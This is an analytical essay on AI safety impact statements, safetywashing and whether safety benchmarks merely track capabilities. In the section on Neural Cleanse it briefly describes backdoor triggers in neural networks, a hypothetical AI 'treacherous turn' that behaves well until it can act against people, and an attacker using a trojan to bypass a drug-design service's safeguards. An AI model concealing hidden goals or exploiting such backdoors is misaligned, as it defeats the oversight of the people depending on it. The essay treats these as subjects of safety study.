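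The answer in *HarmBench* is partly specific to its subject, automated red teaming, in which programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. *HarmBench* points out that such programs could look for failures on ordinary tasks instead of weaknesses in a model's defences, which would make the model more useful. The rest of the answer would fit nearly all safety research, since anything that makes AI more dependable gives companies a reason to use it more widely. The paper describes this danger as "currently outweighed" by its contribution to preventing malicious use, but doesn't estimate either.

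*The WMDP Benchmark* makes the most alarming concession, which is that it might lower the barrier to causing a catastrophe. The paper publishes questions on dangerous subjects, and the same concession would make no sense in a paper on, say, anomaly detection. It is about misuse, though, not general capabilities. It also concerns the questions, while item 9 is a defence of the unlearning method, and neither answer addresses whether the method's benefit outweighs the danger from the questions.

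*The Expertise Problem* comes closest to conceding a serious capabilities externality. Its authors want to improve reward models for safety's sake, but accept that better reward models may also bring existential risk closer. They repeat in item 14 that the work "may also contribute to other capability gains", though they write in item 11 that it does not directly advance capabilities on any applied task. Both can be true, because others might use the improved reward models to build more capable systems. This concession is more substantial than the one about faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket sample because it concerns the paper's main purpose, but the authors don't say how large they expect the effect to be.

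Other answers are harder to assess. *Representation Engineering* argues that its method doesn't broadly improve a model's general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only adjusts its behaviour. Anyone with a method for steering a finished model could make the same argument. The argument is also incomplete, because steering a fixed model might make its answers more accurate as well as safer.

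*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* answers item 9 of its x-risk sheet in one sentence: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." This answer completely fails the test for boilerplate because it could go into any paper. Readers also cannot check it, since the ideas are no longer there. Yet it reports a decision that changed the published paper, which few impact statements do. The authors also wrote "Not applicable" under direct effects, and admitted that later attempts to make AI systems pass their checks could improve capabilities.

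In the sheet for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, the authors concede that people could use the framework to direct AI towards bad ends more comprehensively. They reply that the nations most likely to do so already understand the idea, and that the others need to learn it. This defence would suit almost any AI policy paper that a hostile government might read.

Like the 2020 statements, these sheets leave out any projects that researchers abandoned, so they are bound to favour the work they describe.

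### A story for almost any paper

Safetywashing means presenting work as progress in safety when it mainly advances capabilities or has little bearing on safety. In a 2022 online discussion about it, a former developer of a forecasting platform predicted that x-risk sheets would make the problem worse. The critic compared them to the safety forms that psychology students filled in before running an experiment. Most students, the critic said, did what they wanted anyway and adapted the form to fit just before the deadline.

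The critic's example was the sheet for *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. In item 1, its authors argue that automated forecasts could help settle factual questions behind political decisions, which would leave humanity better able to handle the turbulence AI creates. They list eroded epistemics (people becoming less able to form accurate beliefs) and manipulative AI among the dangers the work addresses directly. For diffuse effects, they suggest forecasting tools could assist legislatures, regulators, industry associations and company managers.

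The critic objected that, at this level of abstraction, most AI papers have some scenario in which they reduce existential risk, whether or not they really do. The critic had spent about two years on the platform, where leading forecasters worked on questions about AI, and had left after concluding that it didn't matter much for alignment. That experience is relevant but limited, since it concerns how useful human forecasts are to alignment researchers rather than how useful automated ones are to governments.

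The objection about abstraction is stronger and easy to test. Joong-Ho Won's 2020 impact statement for his matrix algorithm read "Not applicable". An author could have argued that faster statistical software would help regulators analyse accidents involving AI, and so improve audits and incident reports, two of the diffuse effects that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest. This could happen, but it gives no reason to think that the algorithm matters for human survival.

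The items on capabilities are harder to answer with a story alone. Item 12 lists both efficiency and optimisation, so the same author would have to tick that box or explain why not. The item also applies to forecasting, because "general prediction" is first on its list. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognised this difficulty, calling the use of machine learning to improve political judgement a "tentative" research area that would be less promising if its capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid.

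The ML Safety Newsletter that advertised the workshop prizes also announced $625,000 in prizes for a competition based on Autocast, the forecasting paper's benchmark. This was more than twelve times the amount offered for explaining how a paper relates to existential risk. With this much money available, a weak argument that forecasting reduces that risk could draw researchers and funding away from better work.

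### A case written after the fact

The sample sheets also support the critic because of who wrote them. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet for adversarial training four years after Madry and colleagues published the method, and they themselves linked it to proxies for human values. They did the same for *Neural Cleanse*, a computer security paper about trojans in neural networks.

*Neural Cleanse* uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that, when added to any input, makes a network give a particular answer. If such a pattern exists, it may be the trigger of a trojan. The recovered pattern doesn't look like the original trigger, but developers can use it to detect the trojan and to train the network to ignore it. They need only a small set of clean examples.

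Hendrycks and Mazeika connect trojans to existential risk by treating them as a small-scale model of hidden functions in advanced AI. A future system might behave well until it has the chance to act against people, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Tools that find hidden triggers today might lead to tools that uncover such plans.

Parts of the sheet are specific to the paper. On whether the results are fragile, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention tests on five data sets and many kinds of attack. In item 9, they argue that the optimisation problem is so specific to trojans that work on it is unlikely to improve general capabilities. Item 10 gives the counter-argument that reliable detectors could make armed forces trust AI more and so encourage them to turn it into weapons. They reply in item 15 that the incentives to weaponise AI are strong anyway, and that the same tools would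 make it harder for an attacker to take control of an AI system.

The scenario of mass death is much weaker. It begins with trojans in self-driving cars, which could kill people on a small scale, and calls it "not unreasonable" to think that treacherous turns could kill many more. It also includes an attacker who uses a trojan to get past the safety locks of a drug design service and create biological weapons. Any paper on trojan detection could use both examples. Neither shows that a method for finding triggers planted by people would also find plans an AI system had developed by itself.

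A case written after the research can still be correct, because a detector works equally well whatever its inventors intended. But since the case can be written afterwards, a persuasive sheet is poor evidence that concern about existential risk guided the research. It also doesn't show whether the researchers could have reduced the risk more with another project.

The sample sheets can't show whether the format separates strong cases from weak ones, because Hendrycks and Mazeika chose five papers they already believed reduced risk. A fairer trial would include papers that experts consider irrelevant to existential risk, and equally skilled writers would make the best case for each paper. If readers who saw only the sheets could not pick out the irrelevant papers, the critic would be right.

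### What a written case makes possible

The best reply in the 2022 discussion came from Hendrycks's co-author on *Pragmatic AI Safety*, who worked for him but was not writing on his behalf. The co-author agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought they were much more likely to exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, without leaving a written argument for anyone to attack. Authors can also adjust a spoken explanation to suit each listener, which is harder to do with an explanation published in the paper.

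The sheet's fixed questions limit what authors can leave out. Researchers who describe a capabilities paper as safety work must either admit in items 9 to 14 that it advances capabilities or deny it in a form that others can test. Item 10 also requires them to give part of the case against their own paper. The answer in *SuperHF* about ease of use gives a sceptic a starting point for criticism that the favourable test results would not.

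This reply is convincing about scrutiny. The critic, for example, could quote the forecasting sheet only because its authors had put their argument in writing. But to challenge a sheet, a critic also needs a claim that could turn out to be false. *SuperHF* provides such claims in its measurements, but the statement that forecasting "could help" political leaders would remain true even if no leader ever used a forecast.

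The defence also depends on readers checking the answers. Hendrycks's co-author hoped that funders and reviewers would examine each one, and accepted that no sheet could help funders who approved projects by looking at which boxes were ticked. The co-author was wary of adding sheets to every conference and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding. Researchers like Won would then not have to invent a connection, but the sheets would be filled in by the authors with the most to gain from telling a good story.

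## Can a statement show that a paper improves safety more than capabilities?

Authors can show that their method raises a safety score by more than a general improvement in the model would explain, but only if they measure both safety and general capabilities. A written argument isn't enough, because more capable models often do better on safety tests even if nobody has worked on safety. Even with measurements, the test may be a poor guide to safety, and nobody can measure at publication what other people will later do with the method.

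### Why a better safety score may only show a better model

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* starts from the claim that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage.

Capabilities research has often improved scores on safety metrics unintentionally. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general data set before its particular task, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent that understands the world better can get more done and is also less likely to cause accidents it did not foresee. A team could therefore make ordinary progress on capabilities, run a safety test and truthfully report an improvement in safety.

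Work on a safety goal can also improve capabilities. Some researchers treat truthfulness as a safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Most machine learning research already aims for accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a starting model, A, with two improved versions. Model B has a better safety score and the same capabilities, while model C is better at both. B is more clearly an improvement in safety, because C's extra capabilities might do harm that outweighs its safety gain. They therefore want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers should avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

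Thousands of researchers are already improving general capabilities, so this argument assumes that any safety that comes with those improvements will arrive without help from safety researchers. That assumption is reasonable for broad trends such as accuracy, but weaker for a specific ability that nobody else is working on.

### The two-step test

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and then its effect on an indicator of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or reward in Atari video games. In items 9 to 14 of the x-risk sheet, researchers make much the same comparison in words.

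Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test by plotting image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against how well they detect anomalies. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input. Guessing scores 50 percent and perfect detection scores 100. More accurate classifiers generally detect anomalies better, at least among ordinary ones. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend, while one that improves detection itself can lift the model above it. If the trend held, a classifier with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88 percent at detection, so at some point further progress requires methods that specifically improve detection.

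An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that among ordinary models, one extra point of accuracy goes with one extra point of detection. Two teams start from the same baseline:

| | Accuracy | Detection | Detection predicted from accuracy | Gain beyond the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 76 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Method X | 76 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Method Y | 82 | 86 | 86 | 0 |

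The last column is (S₁ − S₀) − b(C₁ − C₀), where S is the safety score, C is the capabilities score, and b (here 1) is the number of safety points that normally go with one point of capability. The team behind Y could truthfully write that its method improves anomaly detection by six points, but readers need the accuracy figures to see that any other method that raised accuracy by six points would probably have improved anomaly detection as much.

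Two more invented methods show why the raw scores also matter. Method Z reaches 80 for accuracy and 87 for detection. Its higher accuracy predicts four of the seven points it gains in detection, so Z improves the balance by three points but also makes the model more capable. It would satisfy Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic recommendation but fail the more cautious one. Method W makes the model worse at both, lowering accuracy to 70 and detection to 78. Its last column would still show +4, because detection fell by less than the trend predicts.

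The result for X doesn't depend on the slope of the trend, because accuracy did not change, but the result for Y does. If b were 0.8 instead of 1, Y would have gained 1.2 points more than predicted. Real models scatter around a trend, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Measuring the trend across many models

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured such trends for a wide range of safety benchmarks, asking whether models with greater general capabilities also score better on each one. The paper appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 track for datasets and benchmarks. The researchers were mostly at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks came up with the idea for the study, and Mazeika is also an author.

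The study gave each language model a single capabilities score based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. It rescaled the results on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its score on that combination. This score captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 sets of results among 26 chat models (models trained further to follow instructions) and 78.3 percent among 27 base models, which lack that training. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models in the study, scored 4.85, while the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

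Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on the capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. They flipped some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For chat models the results were:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
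| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Social bias | BBQ Ambiguous; CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | −37.3%; 28.5%; 33.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
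| Hard questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Resisting fixed sets of misleading text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By this standard, TruthfulQA is about as closely related to general capabilities as an ordinary capabilities test is. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40 percent low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mainly track capabilities. They got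 similar results when they compared safety scores with the computing power used in training.

A strongly negative correlation needs more care than a low one. Ren and colleagues say that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models usually score lower on it. But a team can raise a model's score by making it more ignorant, and a very weak model scores well without any safety work. Authors who report a better WMDP score therefore still need the second step of the test, which is to show that the model has kept its ordinary abilities.

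The choice of metric can change the result even for a single property. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The first, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy among chat models, while the second, RMS calibration error, had one of only 20.1 percent. For the model's confidence in its chosen answer, the Brier score splits into two terms:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

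where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration, and RMS calibration error is its square root. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its total is 0.24. Another is always 90 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. It is slightly miscalibrated, yet its total is 0.05. Authors who compared these two models by Brier score would credit the wrong one with better calibration.

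### Can researchers guess the answer without measuring?

Ren and colleagues think a statement cannot show this. For most areas of safety research, they list plausible arguments for and against a link with general capabilities. In adversarial robustness, for example, one argument is that robustness is a separate problem from intelligence, and another is that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. They found that these arguments were poor predictors of how safety benchmark scores correlate with capabilities. Similar arguments apply to ANLI and to jailbreaks, but the correlations have opposite signs.

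In *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), Hendrycks and his co-author predicted how several safety goals would relate to general capabilities, and their predictions did better than this suggests. They expected more capable models to seek more power, which fits MACHIAVELLI's measure of power, whose correlation with capabilities is −46.1 percent. They expected capabilities to improve moral decision-making, which fits ETHICS but not MACHIAVELLI's measure of violations, where the correlation is −53.0 percent. They thought capabilities barely help adversarial robustness, which is right for jailbreaks but wrong for ANLI. The comparison is loose because the predictions were about broad areas and the measurements are about individual benchmarks. Still, it suggests that an expert can often guess the direction for an area and be wrong about the particular benchmark in a paper.

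Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly the benchmarks correlate with capabilities, and design them so that this correlation is low. They also recommend that developers claim to have improved safety only if they have improved it relative to capabilities.

A less drastic remedy would be to keep the popular benchmarks but agree to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early work on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included those questions as a comparison for the real test, and scores on them have a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities.

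The study leaves out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because none had well-established benchmarks. Two of the five sample x-risk sheets are about anomaly detection and trojans, so readers cannot use the table to check those sheets' claims about capabilities.

### How far to trust the correlations

Readers commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study by its authors, raised several problems with the study's method. One pointed out that the correlations depend on the models sampled as much as on the benchmark. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers may also have done more safety work on them, which could produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone who wanted a low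 correlation could also get one by choosing which models to include.

One of the study's authors agreed that a correlation doesn't show a causal connection and might not hold for future models, but defended it as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow. The same author thought the method worked best on models trained with similar techniques. In the summary's example of a changing correlation, TruthfulQA appeared to be less closely related to scale among weaker models than it is now.

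If a safety score rises from 50 to 51 as models go from the weakest to the strongest, its correlation with capabilities could be perfect even though the gain is too small for a company to advertise. The worked example needs the slope, which shows how many points a developer can gain by improving capabilities, but Ren and colleagues report slopes for only some benchmarks.

With only 26 models, the correlations in the middle of the table are also uncertain. A measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70 percent, and the range is probably wider because some of the models are closely related. A measured correlation of 80 percent is much more reliable, since even the lower end of its range is nearly 60 percent.

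*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) illustrates this problem. It tested four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −64 percent. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2 percent. An author who tested only the seven could have reported a trade-off between the two benchmarks that disappeared in the larger sample.

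The same study found a more basic fault in R-Judge. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. All five of those models could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent. The first step of the two-step test means little if always giving the same answer can count as an improvement.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and general capability. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that scores on tests of behaviour may depend less on capability than scores on tests of knowledge do. But *PropensityBench* used Chatbot Arena to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues had treated it as an alignment benchmark. Similarly, *Safety, or Just Capability?* used GPQA as a test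 of knowledge, while Ren and colleagues had listed it under safety. Authors have to decide which tests measure safety and which measure capability before they can compare progress on the two.

Safety benchmarks may also measure different things under the same name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and compared how models ranked on those labelled as testing the same thing. The rankings were similar for capability benchmarks but not for safety benchmarks. The paper notes that a concept such as fairness may have several separate parts, so the mismatch does not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

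In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between models. Training a model to refuse more requests could therefore raise its score on several benchmarks without changing its truthfulness.

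These newer studies used different benchmarks from Ren and colleagues, so they are only partial checks of that work. Together they suggest that the second step of the test is more reliable than the first, because researchers can measure general capability fairly consistently, but a gain on one safety benchmark may not carry over to another.

### The dispute over human feedback

The hardest case for the test is RLHF, the method of training on human ratings that *SuperHF* set out to simplify. Many researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite this line of work as an example of pursuing a safety goal in a way that predictably improves capabilities too. They point out that people prefer smarter models, so a model trained on ratings of its summaries or computer code will get better at those tasks. Search engines and translation systems already used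 human feedback for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

Ren and colleagues' figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support the point about preferences. Some of the best base models also did better on MT-Bench than many chat models, so a strong model can do well on this test without being trained as a chatbot. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with RMS calibration error 11.5 percent higher on average. Base and chat models differ in more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

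Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same techniques.

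Christiano thought RLHF's effect on capabilities was small. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He thought avoiding it might even be dangerous, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do and then face a more abrupt change later. He estimated that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, but stressed that this was a wild guess. He did not claim that all RLHF research was good for safety, and wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure.

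The main critic in the comments thought Christiano had overlooked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released shortly before. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to its free chat interface and to people not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

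Commenters looked for evidence to settle this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, so comparing them came close to a natural experiment. Christiano said direct comparisons showed a real but modest difference. One user had run small Turing tests with the older model and found ChatGPT much better at conversation. But the two text-davinci models may also have differed in their training data. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved chatbot, as a sign of what happens without RLHF, although this relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

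Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they defined their terms. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic still thought the extra money would be three to five times as effective as ordinary AI spending at speeding up progress, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

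Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. The reply was that doing something sooner, or in a different way, does make a difference, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is a fair answer, but Christiano's defence depends on the timing mattering more for safety than for capabilities, and neither side offered a way to measure that.

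The two-step test would not have settled the dispute. It could have shown that RLHF makes a particular model more useful, which both sides accept. They disagreed about how companies and investors responded and what would have happened otherwise.

### Objections to the test

Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities because certain safety problems only appear in capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study plenty of neglected safety problems now. They add that others will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. But Christiano, drawing on his own experience, believed that building RLHF produced more realistic examples of failure to study. Both could be right about different problems. In a paper like those Christiano has in mind, authors could say which experiment the extra capability made possible, so that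 readers can judge whether an existing model would have been good enough.

A safety gain can also be valuable even if it correlates with capabilities. If a more accurate model tells fewer people that a dangerous myth is true, the people it no longer misleads benefit, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness. They object to devoting scarce safety research to problems that will shrink anyway. They also object to assuming that the overall risk falls, because the same progress makes models more useful to someone building a weapon.

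Past success can also produce a high correlation. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that every stronger model is also safer. If researchers invented such a technique and every developer adopted it, the relevant benchmark would start to track capabilities closely. A later reader might then dismiss the benchmark as prone to safetywashing. Ren and colleagues would reply that researchers should move on at that point, but the team that invented the technique would still deserve credit. To judge that team's paper fairly, a reader would need to use the trend from before the technique existed.

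The most serious limit is that authors cannot measure what other people will later do with their work. OpenAI's early work on RLHF came about five years before ChatGPT, and even after ChatGPT's release, informed people disagreed about the work's effect on capabilities. A forum proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, said that as far as its author knew, nobody had thoroughly and systematically studied how to weigh such effects. The author worried that researchers might be rationalising what they already wanted to do, and suggested that up to four people spend up to two years on the question.

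### What numbers add to a statement

If authors report both scores and name the models they compared, another team can check whether the gain is larger than the trend predicts. The 2026 results suggest it is also worth testing on another safety benchmark with the same label.

Estimating a trend requires results from many models, which is expensive for a small team. Benchmark creators therefore have good reason to publish the trend's correlation and slope, so that other authors can test one model and compare it with the trend. Testing may also become cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97 to 99 percent.

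Authors could still mislead readers by choosing a convenient measure of capability. For example, the team behind method Y could leave out accuracy and report an unrelated skill that had not changed. Using several broad tests would make this harder, as would requiring authors to choose the tests before seeing the results. Theoretical papers have no model to test, so their authors can only argue that the work improves safety more than capabilities.

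Both scores measure a model's performance, while an x-risk sheet is about the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much an eight-point gain in anomaly detection would lower that chance, or how much a six-point gain in accuracy would raise it, so authors still have to make that part of the case in words.

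## Did impact statements change what researchers chose to study?

There is no good evidence that impact statements changed what machine learning researchers chose to study. Researchers sometimes drop or redesign a project because of the harm it could do, but the reasons they give in interviews include a supervisor's veto, a user's complaint and comments on Reddit. A few credit a written statement and an expert panel's comments on it, but they wrote that statement while applying for a grant.

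### What would count as an effect

If impact statements influence the choice of topic, some researchers will have abandoned, redesigned or begun a project because they had to write a statement. This is hard to establish because researchers often change their plans for other reasons, such as a failed experiment, the end of a grant or another team publishing first. To attribute a change to the statement, an evaluator has to know what similar researchers did when they didn't have to write one.

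The 2020 NeurIPS requirement applied to every submission that year, so it left no comparable group of researchers who didn't have to write a statement. Researchers with very theoretical papers could opt out, but they already studied different subjects from everyone else. Any difference between 2019 and 2020 authors could be due to something else that changed in 2020.

Authors also had to write the statement after they had done the research, so the requirement could influence only their next project. By then, they might have a new job, a new grant and a new generation of models to work with. Papers abandoned because of the requirement would be the clearest evidence that it worked, but the conference has no record of them.

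A small effect would also be easy to miss in the conference's totals. If the requirement had led one team in a hundred to choose a different topic, that would be about 95 projects, based on the 9,467 papers submitted in 2020. A change of that size might well justify the time authors spent on the statements.

### How rarely papers mentioned harm before 2020

The effect on what authors wrote is much clearer, because papers from earlier years provide a baseline. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose influential papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values, and two periods ten years apart to avoid mistaking a short-lived trend for a lasting one.

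The six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They also graded how each paper dealt with possible negative impacts, from no mention to a discussion that deepens the reader's understanding. They gave the top grade to any discussion as detailed as the ones authors normally give of technical implications, whether or not they found it convincing. Two people graded 40 of the papers, and their agreement was substantial.

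Of the 100 papers Birhane and colleagues graded, 98 did not mention negative impacts, one mentioned them without discussion, and one discussed them. None received the top grade. In the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings, about 90 percent of papers had an impact statement that was more than an opt-out. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because some of the 2020 statements covered only benefits, and Birhane and colleagues would have missed a passage on harm in an appendix. But these differences are very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

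Even so, the gap reveals little about topics, since an author can attach a paragraph on harm to the paper she would have written anyway. A second grade in the same study comes closer to the question, because it concerns how authors justified their choice of project:

| How the paper justified the project | Share of the 100 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Did not mention a need in society | 68% |
| Named a need but did not explain the connection | 17% |
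| Explained the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explained the connection rigorously | 4% |

Authors mostly justified their work on technical grounds. Performance was a stated value in 96 percent of the papers and novelty in 77 percent, while no paper mentioned justice or autonomy. If impact statements had changed how researchers choose projects, later papers should justify those projects differently. Grading highly cited papers from after 2020 in the same way would show whether they do, but a change might mean only that authors had learned to describe the same kind of work in new terms.

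### When researchers think about consequences

Interviews can reveal decisions that published papers don't mention. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. All did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas.

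All 20 interviewees said it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and another four said they spent none. They thought about consequences when they were required to, for example in a grant application, an ethics application or a conference's impact statement. One interviewee thought a conference statement makes researchers consider societal issues "when they are writing" and not "when they are designing studies".

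This suggests that a requirement gets researchers to think about consequences, at least while they fill in the form. Whether they think further depends on obstacles that a form doesn't remove. The interviewees felt pressure to publish quickly and had no method for anticipating harm. Junior researchers relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses. Several interviewees thought good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse.

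Others mistakenly trusted their university's institutional review board to catch problems. Under US rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research.

Researchers' experience with their own work influenced their choices more than impact statements did. Eighteen of the 20 said that their research had had unintended consequences after testing or deployment, and 13 described how this affected later decisions. Three adjusted a current project, three found a new direction, three ended a project or gave up an idea, and five consulted experts (one person did two of these things). Supporters of impact statements hope for these changes, but here they had other causes. One researcher changed topic after reading Reddit comments on a video about the work. Another began a doctorate with an idea that the supervisor turned down because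 of its possible negative uses.

Funding could counteract the influence of impact statements on what researchers chose to study. One interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said "that is kind of why they were funding us". An impact statement at the end of such a project would have described a consequence the funder had intended.

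Do and colleagues caution that the interviewees may have exaggerated their concern, as people often do when they might be blamed. This makes the interviewees' admission that they rarely act on that concern more credible. The sample is small, though, and leaves out theorists, industry researchers and anyone outside North America, so the proportions may be quite different among those groups.

### Asking before the money arrives

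If timing is the main weakness of the NeurIPS rule, a funder is better placed than a conference to ask about a project's impact. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, has recommended that research leaders review downstream consequences earlier in the research process. Stanford University had already started doing this in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for certain AI grants don't receive the money until they complete a review of their project's risks to society.

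Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it worked in its first year:

1. Researchers submitted a statement with their grant proposal, usually of about a page for a small grant. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explained how they would reduce those risks through specific design decisions.
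2. The funding programme judged the proposals on scientific merit and passed on the ones it wanted to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. They rated their level of concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel cleared some projects and asked other teams to respond. If the response was inadequate, the exchange continued by email or in a meeting.
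5. The panel sent its recommendation to the funding programme, which kept the final decision.

In early versions of the statement, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, much as some NeurIPS authors did. The organisers therefore began to require that the second half of the statement give a plan for reducing each risk.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so it did not stop any project that had passed the merit review.

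The panel obtained commitments from researchers. One team planned to build AI tutoring systems, which it said would help teachers do more. The panel asked what would prevent schools from using the systems to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team kept its topic but agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity.

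Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way of detecting stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers and repressive governments could abuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel returned their statement and one of its chairs met them, they agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other developers, but they would not stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

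### What applicants said they changed

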